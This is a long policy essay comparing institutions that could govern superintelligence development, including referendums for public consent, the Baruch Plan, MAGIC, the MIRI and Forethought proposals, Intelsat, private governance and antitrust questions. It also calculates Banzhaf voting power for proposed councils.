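A government can accept all these terms without asking its citizens. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including AI researchers and public figures.

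The statement asks for public agreement before lifting the prohibition, but not before imposing it. The difference is defensible, because building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, while a ban mainly restricts the few who could build it. The demand therefore applies directly to a tier like Forethought's, which intends to build superintelligence. It would apply to the American and Chinese council that Scher and colleagues propose only when the council wanted to end the halt. Their paper cites the statement in its introduction but does not list public approval among its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions. Those conditions include a long record of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project, and world leaders could add more.

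The statement does not define strong buy-in. Opinion polls are the cheapest measure, but they are not binding, and respondents may not have considered the question before. A vote in an elected parliament is more deliberate, though its members may have been elected on unrelated issues such as taxes and hospitals. Referendums are the most direct method, and a few countries have used them to decide on international commitments. Swiss voters rejected joining the UN by three to one in 1986. In 2002 they approved it with 55% of the vote and a majority of 12 cantons to 11, so a different result in one canton would have kept Switzerland out.

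Ireland's experience is more worrying. Its voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008. The government obtained some assurances from the other members and asked again sixteen months later, when 67% voted in favour. Asking again was reasonable, since the terms were clearer and a later government could still have tried to renegotiate or leave. With superintelligence, the public might not be able to reverse a yes. If governments could ask again after each no and needed only one yes, they would probably win eventually. A fair rule might require two votes in favour, several years apart, or a majority much larger than half.

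It is also unclear whose approval should count. Requiring a majority in every country would give each country a veto, and governments would control the result in dictatorships. Counting votes worldwide would avoid the vetoes, but a 60% majority would still leave more than three billion people living with a risk they or their parents had rejected. No voting rule can turn a majority's approval into the consent of each person. A demanding but conceivable standard would require large majorities, on every continent, in most of the countries that can hold a free vote, and an assembly chosen by lottery to hear from people in the rest.

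The wording of the question would matter as much as the majority. Many people might approve of "a safe superintelligence that cures diseases" because that wording assumes it is safe. A useful ballot would describe the evidence of safety, state who would control the system and explain that the prohibition would continue if voters said no. Voters who approved of superintelligence in principle could then still reject the nine governments that proposed to own it.

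## States, an international agency, developers or a mixed body

Voters who rejected ownership by nine governments might still accept another kind of body. The candidates are leading states, an international agency, the companies that build AI, and bodies that mix governments with companies. They differ in where they get their authority, how they enforce and whom they answer to, so they fail in different ways.

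### Leading states

Domestic law gives a government authority over its own AI companies, but not over a laboratory in another country. There it must rely on that country's consent or on a claim of self-defence. A leading state may be able to act without either, because it has satellites, spies, sanctions, export controls and armed forces. The other candidates would have to rely on states for these.

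The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues leaves force entirely to states. Any party may launch a Protective Action on its own judgement, but as soon as security permits it must publish a statement identifying the target and the conditions for stopping. The Executive Council then reviews the action. But the council's proactive decisions require consensus, so the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against their own strikes.

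States answer mainly to their own citizens, or in China's case to the Communist Party leadership, and they keep much of their evidence secret. Belfield lists secrecy as a key cause of several Cold War panics that encouraged arms racing, including the American "missile gap". In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by the end of 1961 satellite photographs had shown it had very few. Belfield proposes internal debate, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. These remedies would help Americans more than they would help a country wrongly accused of hiding AI clusters.

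### The Baruch Plan

An international agency would get its authority from a treaty and answer to many governments instead of one. The most ambitious attempt to create such an agency for a dangerous technology was the 1946 American plan for atomic energy.

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, concluded that inspection alone would fail as long as countries ran their own dangerous plants, because the same plant could make fuel or bombs. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions.

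The Authority would have had no army. Its plants would have been spread among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn the others, who could still use the plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added penalties for violators and insisted that no Security Council veto should protect them. Acheson thought these changes would only give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rules were.

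Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal that reversed the order of the steps. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would also have required Moscow to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb project, in favour of an Authority it expected the United States and its friends to dominate.

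The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb the previous year, and probably no version of the plan would have stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

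The problem of who goes first would be at least as hard for AI. A country that handed its best models to an agency could not take them back if its rivals turned out to be cheating. Its rivals would worry that its engineers still knew how to build them, and the country itself could not rule that out.

### One exclusive developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an AI agency much like the Atomic Development Authority. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would move to stronger models only if that worked, and then slowly. Every country could join and share the benefits, which would probably start with scientific discoveries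 such as new medicines. However, only vetted researchers could work inside the agency.

Member states, not MAGIC itself, would enforce MAGIC's monopoly. They would order cloud companies to refuse large training runs, and would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this to need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. This tracking works for a start-up that rents its computers, but much less well for a company that owns its data centres, and not at all for a government's secret project.

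An exclusive developer makes violations easy to recognise because any large training run outside it is illegal. The Atomic Development Authority would have had the same advantage. But an exclusive developer has no competitor to expose its mistakes. MAGIC's researchers would work in separate compartments under threat of imprisonment for leaks, and MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with member states. If its idea of a provably safe model was wrong, few outsiders would be able to notice. The proposal gives little detail about who would direct MAGIC or remove its leaders.

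Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. They did suggest that the United States and a few other countries, which oversaw most advanced AI development in 2023, could start with national moratoriums and build a treaty on them. Chinese companies have since come close enough to the frontier that a moratorium without China would not give MAGIC a monopoly for long.

### Whether an agency without forces can enforce

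The agency in the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, review training runs, order a pause if a model looked dangerous and approve every transfer of AI chips in declared facilities. These are substantial powers over countries that cooperate, but the agency would not build AI or use force.

The body would depend almost completely on the United States and China, so its inspectors would work for the two governments whose laboratories most need inspecting. The two countries make up the Executive Council, which appoints the director for four years, renewable once, and can recall the director early. Either country can veto the body's decisions, and together they pay its regular budget. The body would also rely mainly on national intelligence services for information about hidden clusters, because Scher and colleagues think it would be unprecedented to require an agency to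 have adequate intelligence services of its own.

The IAEA also has no forces. On 7 March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The agency could not stop a powerful member from acting on a false belief, but it did leave a public record that the belief was unsupported.

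The International Atomic Energy Agency had more influence in the case of Iran. In February 2006 its board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December with Russian and Chinese votes. Both countries would probably have been less willing to act on American intelligence alone. An agency can thus turn one state's suspicion into a finding that other states are prepared to act on, which is a large part of enforcement even if someone else supplies the force.

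Other states will trust those findings only if the agency can also reach conclusions that its strongest members dislike. The United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei in 2005, but it found little support on a board of 35 countries and gave up. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block a director's second term by withholding its agreement. The draft lets the director publish details of the body's model reviews when this may reduce the risk of human extinction, but a director who used that power against a council member might lose the job.

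Chips that stop working without an agency's continuing approval could give it a way to enforce rules without soldiers. The agency would still depend on the countries that make chips, because they could manufacture some without the lock. Existing chips also lack it. An agency with neither forces nor this control could document violations and recommend a response. If its members could also veto what it published, it would mostly be endorsing their decisions.

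### A consortium of developers

The companies that build advanced AI understand it better than any government or agency. A consortium of them could share warnings, test one another's models and agree on limits within weeks. Its authority would come from its members' contracts and from others' respect for their expertise. But it would have no public mandate, and its members answer to shareholders, customers and the courts.

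A body of developers could enforce its rules only by commercial means. Members could refuse to sell a reckless developer computing power or access to their models, but they could not search that developer's offices or seize its chips. The companies seem to recognise that they need a government. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

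A consortium is also likely to conclude that safety requires keeping competitors out. An American dispute over electrical wiring shows how. Many state and local governments write the National Electrical Code into law, but a private association drafts it. In 1980 the association was about to approve plastic pipes for carrying wires in buildings. Steel-pipe makers, who argued that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The hazard might have been real, but a vote packed by steel-pipe makers was a bad way to judge it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to this conduct.

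### The dispute over a joint slowdown

The same laws became an obstacle for AI developers in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that they accused the companies of illegally agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require, which they said would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation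 or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

To win, the plaintiffs would have to show an agreement. Four executives who endorse the same idea in public on the same day may only be expressing opinions. Companies do not break the main American antitrust statute by independently deciding to slow down.

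If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the antitrust laws do not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. A promise by AI companies to slow their progress looks uncomfortably similar, although they could argue that they are improving a product and not protecting a price.

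Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work could begin without one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to defence legislation. The administration was hostile, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and an exemption at once. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the industry, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI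 Frontier*, although they too wanted a way to hold safety talks.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The Chamber, a business lobby, suggested as one possible answer that the companies need no exemption, because existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation if the cooperation is narrow enough.

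In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate.

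How much legal protection a consortium needs depends on what it does. Sharing safety test results carries little risk if the companies leave out prices and product plans, but agreeing to delay their own models is much riskier. An enforcer tier made up of developers would go further and prevent other companies from building agents. If its members did this by jointly refusing to supply a newcomer, courts could treat it as a boycott. The members would need a law authorising it, and their authority would then come from the legislature that passed it, which would presumably want to supervise them too.

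### How Intelsat combined governments and companies

Forethought named its plan after Intelsat because Intelsat was an international body that combined public authority with commercial expertise. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's origin to the American government's wish in the early 1960s for a quick success in space and for influence in developing countries. The government expected that if it did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a satellite monopoly that served only rich countries.

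American officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department wanted private ownership because it expected that to be faster, while the State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments. Congress compromised in 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with public duties. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares, and the general public held the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the president appointed three more directors.

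In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat under an interim agreement. Intelsat owned the satellites, COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for contracts to build it. Members invested in Intelsat, paid for the service they used, and received a return and free access to the technical information. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

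The permanent agreements of 1973 separated the public and commercial sides more clearly. Governments, called Parties, met in an assembly where each had one vote. Each government also designated a telecommunications operator, often its own postal and telephone service, as a Signatory. The Signatories invested the money and voted according to how much they used the system, and a board based on shares supervised daily business. This let governments debate policy without also having to make purchasing decisions, such as which rockets to buy.

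The arrangement had built-in conflicts of interest. COMSAT managed the system for all members while representing the United States within it, and AT&T, one of COMSAT's largest shareholders, also owned undersea cables that competed with satellites. The other members used the 1973 agreements to take management away from COMSAT, in a transition that lasted until 1979. They could do this because the United States had accepted from the start that it would renegotiate the terms, and had expected to lose influence when it did.

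Intelsat is a good precedent for cooperation but a weak one for enforcement. Its members agreed to use a single global system, but they never had to stop a hostile country from launching satellites, and the Soviet Union set up its own small network in 1971. The permanent agreements allowed regional systems, which, along with fibre-optic cables, took much of Intelsat's business. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to court developing countries, and in 2001 the members privatised Intelsat. Competition only reduced Intelsat's profits, whereas a competitor to an AI enforcer tier could be the disaster the tier exists to prevent.

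### Companies with shares but no votes

Forethought would let companies buy shares in its AGI project to raise money and make the plan easier for the industry to accept. It would deny them board seats and votes to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. Companies have no citizens to answer to, so this restriction seems right as far as it goes.

The companies would still have influence, because the project would contract its AI development to one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The board would depend on the contractor for most of the evidence about whether a model was safe to release, and a release would raise the value of the contractor's shares. Forethought's contractor would resemble COMSAT in this respect, but a government board can judge whether a satellite works much more easily than whether a model is deceiving its testers.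 The board would need its own technical staff who held no shares in the contractor.

The foreign governments on the board would have a limited role as well. Under the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), they would have meaningful influence over relatively few decisions, and the United States would "call the shots day to day". Forethought expects this to make the project more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic. It also worries that any international project could fall behind its competitors, or become incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. Its plan is therefore closer to American management under international supervision than to joint management.

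### Selling shares to the world

The 2025 Open Global Investment model would let one or more companies lead the development of AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States. People and governments worldwide could buy voting shares. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make this promise more credible, the companies could put some of their data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promise.

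Supporters of the model can point out that property law is old and familiar, while a new international body would be untested. Chinese investors who owned part of an American AI company would also lose money if their government sabotaged it. The model is closer to present arrangements than any treaty, so it could start soon.

It might also spread ownership more widely than an American government project would. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. By a rough calculation, it is about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, and probably between 0.90 and 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both are extremely unequal, and the second would still leave out most of humanity, because most people own no shares. Under the model, governments, pension funds and charities could address this by buying shares on behalf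 of people who cannot afford them.

Owning shares may bring little control. In one illustration of the model, ordinary shares have one vote each, while a special class, which could go to founders, has a thousand votes per share. If one share in a hundred were special, the holders of that class would have 91% of the votes. Even an equal vote would only give investors a say in what the company did within the host's laws, and the host could still forbid exports of the best models.

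The model also leaves enforcement to governments. In the single-company version, the host government might cut off competitors' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust law so that the company could buy those competitors. The shareholders would own the agents, and the host government would prevent everyone else from having agents. An excluded country would then face the United States government as the enforcer, acting for the benefit of a company in which that country might hold a few shares.

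### Belfield's ranking

Belfield compares three Western projects for building advanced AI: a private one, a national one, and his own proposal, a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven properties.

| Properties | Ranked 1 | Ranked 2 | Ranked 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate; safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial; peaceful; not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
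| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project ranks first on five properties and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle. He also leaves out any project that includes China or belongs to the United Nations, so his allied project is only the most legitimate of three Western options.

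He ranks the private project last on legitimacy because a company would make decisions for all of humanity with little guarantee that it would share the benefits. A national project has a similar problem, since one country would decide for everyone. The allied project does better because several democratically accountable governments would form it. However, the United States would still make the decisions, so a Canadian voter could hold Ottawa responsible for joining the project or staying in it, but not for what the project did.

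Belfield replies that allies could leave, so Washington would have to keep most of them reasonably content. They have some leverage because they control much of the chip supply and could threaten to start their own project. He admits that this threat is not very credible, especially for Japan and South Korea, which depend on American protection against China. The leverage would also shrink once the partnership had its chips and models, because he proposes putting the computing clusters in the United States, under American security.

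The same doubt affects the rankings on peace and misuse. Belfield argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from an allied project, because nobody could secretly persuade all the allies and companies to agree to one. This argument is convincing if an attack would require their agreement. If an American president could order the attack from American data centres, the allies might learn of it only afterwards. Forethought's shutdown switches and divided model weights deal with this problem more directly by making the other members' cooperation physically necessary.

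His case for the allied project's safety is stronger. Partners who are paying for a training run will ask for evidence about its risks, and some of it could go to rivals to reassure them. A project with a clear lead would also be under less pressure to skip precautions, although China might respond to the lead by speeding up.

The private project is the most feasible because it already exists. Belfield ranks the national project second, but he thinks nationalisation or a fully state-run project is very unlikely, since buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce legal resistance. A national project would probably have to be a partnership with companies too. It would be more feasible than the allied project mainly because fewer parties would have to agree to it.

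The total ranks, 10 for the allied project and 16 for each of the others, mean little because adding ranks gives a small advantage in security the same weight as a large one in peace. Adding them also counts feasibility as one virtue among seven, although a project that never starts provides none of the other six. A founder who thought the allied project had only a small chance of happening might do better to improve the existing private projects.

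### Rules that cross borders by contract

One argument for building on the private projects is that a company can apply its rules wherever it does business, whereas a treaty binds a country only after its government ratifies it. In 2006 five payment-card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council to manage common security rules. A shop in Nairobi that takes their cards has to follow those rules, although no parliament voted for them, or risk penalties or losing the ability to accept cards. Cloud companies could similarly require safety tests from any developer, in any country, that rented enough computing power.

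In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a domestic system that could make private rules more accountable. Government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, and AI developers could choose to join one. If the body certified that a developer met a high standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies could also pass safety information between companies, which Ball thinks antitrust law makes hard for them to share directly. He prefers competing bodies to a central regulator partly because he doubts that government could adapt quickly enough.

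Shipping shows the danger of letting companies choose who certifies them. Private classification societies inspect ships worldwide, and shipowners pay them. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which had a valid certificate from an Italian society, broke apart off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of French coast. French courts later convicted the society as well as the owner. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and a government that could withdraw a body's authorisation would have some control over lax inspectors. But that control would be national, so a private body that worked in fifty countries would need authorisation from fifty governments or would escape the control of most of them.

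Private governance also works only on those who want something from it. A shop that wants to accept cards or a start-up that wants to rent computers will follow the rules. A developer that declined to join one of Ball's bodies would lose its legal protection but could go on building agents. A government that trains an agent in a military laboratory, on chips it owns, can't be stopped by cancelling a contract.

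## Votes, vetoes and the review of membership

Stopping that laboratory would require other governments to agree to act. Most proposals leave such decisions to a vote. A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence, because its vote may never change the result despite a large share, or may change it often despite a small one.

### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in 1965, measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. The calculation covers every combination of members whose votes would pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a combination if the proposal would fail without its vote. Member i's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, η_i, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members, or β_i = η_i / Σ_j η_j in the notation of *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with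 the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025).

Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 of 100 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Three combinations can pass it: the first member with the second, the first with the third, or all three. The first member is decisive in all three combinations, and each of the others is decisive in one. This gives the first member 60% of the power and the others 20% each, although the second has 49 times as many votes as the third.

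A member can even have a vote that never affects the outcome. Kovács and colleagues describe the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference.

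### Power in Forethought's plan

In Forethought's plan, votes are proportional to equity. The United States has 52%, the eight other founders together have 15%, non-member countries in good standing have 10%, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include the choice of contractor, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, enforcement and amendments to the treaty. The list does not include starting a training run or using a model inside the project before deployment, so the United States could apparently decide those alone. The draft treaty also lets the project change the limit on outside training runs, and that is not on the list either. The United States might therefore be able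 to tighten a rule that binds every other country without anyone else's agreement.

We can work out who has power over major decisions by treating the eight smaller founders as equal, with 1.875% of the votes each, and each of the two outside groups, the countries in good standing and the later investors, as a single voter. No major decision can pass without the United States, because everyone else together has only 48%. At least five smaller founders must also agree. If five, six or seven do, they and the United States have at most 65.1% of the votes, so at least one outside group must also vote in favour. If all eight agree, they and the United States have 67%, which is just enough without either group.

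There are 56 ways to choose five of the eight smaller founders, 28 ways to choose six, eight ways to choose seven and one way to choose all eight. With five, six or seven of them, a proposal can pass if one or both outside groups support it. With all eight, it can also pass without either group. This gives 3 × (56 + 28 + 8) + 4 = 280 winning combinations. The United States is decisive in all 280, each smaller founder in 106 and each outside group in 92, for a total of 1,312 decisive votes.

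| Body and decision | Member | Share of votes | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's plan, ordinary | United States | 52% | 100% |
| | Everyone else together | 48% | 0% |
| Forethought's plan, major | United States | 52% | 21.3% |
| | Each of eight other founders | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| | Countries in good standing | 10% | 7.0% |
| | Later investors | 23% | 7.0% |
| UN Security Council | Each permanent member | 6.7% | 16.7% |
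| | Each elected member | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MIRI council | United States and China, each | 50% | 50% |
| | All other parties | 0% | 0% |

The smaller founders' power over major decisions is far greater than their share of the votes, and the later investors' power is far smaller. The investors' 23% gives them no more power than the 10% held by the countries in good standing, because either is enough to supply the remaining votes a proposal needs to pass.

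The small founders owe their power to the rule that six founders must agree, which lets any four founders block a proposal. Forethought includes this rule in its summary of the plan, but the draft treaty text requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that text alone, the United States would have 51.6% of the power and each smaller founder 1.6%. A government such as Canada's should probably care more about getting the six-founder rule into the treaty than about a slightly larger share of the equity.

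Most of this power is power to block. *Voting in the European Union*, a paper on the EU's Council, distinguishes the power to prevent a decision from the power to bring one about. The United States could defeat all 280 winning combinations by withdrawing its vote, but it could turn only 280 of the 1,768 losing combinations, about 16%, into winning ones by changing sides. A smaller founder could defeat 38% of the winning combinations and turn 6% of the losing ones into winning ones.

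Other indices give different numbers. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a member's vote completes the majority when members join a coalition one at a time in random order. It gives the United States 40.6% of the power over major decisions, each smaller founder 5.9% and each outside group 6.2%. The choice of index matters even more for the Security Council. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) reports that a permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected one on the Banzhaf index, a hundred times on Shapley–Shubik and two and a half times on Deegan–Packel. Abe points out that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to quote the index that makes power look concentrated, and its supporters have the opposite incentive.

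These indices also leave out politics. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but some governments rarely agree. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) recalculates the Security Council's figures for members that refuse to vote together. An elected member that never votes with one of the permanent members loses all its power, because every resolution needs all five of them. In Forethought's plan, a country that bought shares and then always opposed the United States would never cast a decisive vote for anything.

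Alliances can change the result just as much. If the eight smaller founders always voted together, a major decision would need only their agreement and that of the United States. The bloc and the United States would have equal power, and the outside groups would have none.

### Shares without votes

The draft treaty leaves open whether companies' shares, which carry no votes, still count towards the total. The answer could determine who controls the project.

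If companies bought all the shares set aside for later investors, and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. That is more than two thirds, so only the founders' rule would restrain it. The countries in good standing would have 13% of the votes and, like Luxembourg, no power. If the final treaty also left out the founders' rule, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty.

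If the companies' shares stayed in the count as permanent abstentions, a proposal would still need 66.7 of the full 100 points. The countries in good standing would have 19.4% of the power, almost as much as the United States with 19.8%. Their influence would depend almost entirely on how the companies' shares are counted, and nobody has written that rule yet. It is also unclear whether these countries would vote at all, because they would own equity without being members.

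The same problem could arise on the first day, before any company had invested, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares did not count, the United States would start with more than two thirds of the votes and keep them until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. The timing of the sales is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to choose how long it kept those votes.

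### Vetoes and the ability to act

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. This produces 848 winning combinations. Each permanent member is decisive in all of them and each elected member in 84. By this measure, the ten elected members together have about 16.5% of the power, although they hold two thirds of the votes. The calculation treats an abstention as a no, but in practice a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass.

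*Designing Stable Elections* (2020) compares these rules with those before 1965, when the council had six elected members and a resolution needed seven votes. The reform moved some power from the permanent members to the elected ones, but most of the elected members' gain came from adding seats. Each elected member's share rose only from 1.59% to 1.65%.

Scher and colleagues propose a council whose consensus rule gives the United States and China half the power each. The council can invite other parties to its deliberations and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote. An invited party could get the decision it wants by persuading both members, but it could do that just as well by lobbying them from outside.

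Giving more countries a veto would spread power more evenly but could stop a council from acting. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Security Council with eleven permanent and fourteen elected members, but the proposal failed. Abe calculates that power would have been less concentrated in that Council than in today's, even if a resolution had needed the votes of all eleven permanent members. But if each member voted by tossing a coin, today's Council would pass about one resolution in 39, and the proposed Council would pass about one in 2,100 if a resolution needed the votes of all eleven permanent members and four elected ones.

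Real governments don't vote by coin toss, and they may find compromises when a rule forces them to. Still, Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) cites a survey of about a thousand delegates to some fifty organisations, in which organisations with consensus rules got lower ratings for solving problems. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) find all the major systems unsatisfactory. They argue that it is hard to design a rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests.

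### What happens when members cannot agree

Because members may often fail to agree, the most important part of a voting rule can be what happens when they don't. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of both council members, the United States and China. Neither has to recuse itself, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each country gather its own intelligence and giving both everything the technical body learns.

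The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled these inspections, has the opposite default. A requested inspection goes ahead unless, within twelve hours, three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Neither the country that requested the inspection nor the country under suspicion may vote. No country has ever requested one, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a powerful member.

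The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the usual effect of the veto. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Russia and China could therefore block new sanctions but not the return of the old ones. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September over Russian and Chinese objections.

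An enforcer tier could choose a different default for each kind of decision. If the main danger is an agent that escapes control, a small minority should be able to pause a training run, and restarting it should take a large majority. Forethought's plan puts deployment and enforcement under the same rule. Four founders could stop a reckless deployment, but they could also protect a friendly country that had broken the training limit from enforcement.

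A minority that can pause a project can also use that power to extract concessions. Intelsat's first agreement partly addressed this problem. According to Forethought's history of the agreement, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant some European support. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever. A similar time limit would suit budget disputes better than safety disputes, where members might wait sixty days and then go ahead with a dangerous model.

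Physical controls can give members powers that the voting rule does not. Under Forethought's plan, six founders must agree to decrypt the model's weights, however few votes they hold, so six smaller founders could unlock a model that they had no power to deploy without the United States. The shutdown switches would let New Zealand, with less than 2% of the votes, stop the work by itself. The founders would need to make the voting rules and the physical controls consistent, or whoever reached a switch first could decide a dispute.

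### Who applies the criteria

Members also decide who else may join, stay or leave, and these decisions can raise or lower their own voting power. Kovács and colleagues calculate that if six Western Balkan countries joined the European Union, the smallest current members would gain power in its Council. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every current member would lose some power. Members who understand their voting rule could therefore favour or oppose an applicant because of its effect on their own power, regardless of its merits.

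Under a consensus rule, existing members always lose power when a new one joins. A third member of the MIRI council would cut the American and Chinese shares of power from a half to a third each, and could veto anything the two agreed on. Scher and colleagues allow for later members but set out no procedure for admitting them. Changing the council's structure requires an amendment, which both existing members must approve. All parties could attend a review conference every three years and could recommend changes at any time, but the council would not have to adopt them. If India developed a leading AI industry, it could meet every criterion for a seat that the paper mentions, and either the United States or China could still keep it out.

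Forethought's rule on admission is more generous, because the major decision is whether to exclude an applicant that is willing to invest and obey the rules. If any four founders refuse to exclude it, the applicant gets in. For example, the United States alone could not keep China out unless the founders' rule no longer applied and enough shares were no longer counted. It might still be able to delay the sale of the shares China needed to buy.

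Amendments raise a harder problem because they can change the criteria themselves. In Forethought's plan, the United States could veto any amendment that reduced its own share. The founders together would have 67% of the votes, so they could take away the benefits promised to countries in good standing even if every other country objected. Buchanan and Keohane want international bodies to be able to revise their terms of accountability, but if only incumbents can revise those terms, they can just as easily make them worse.

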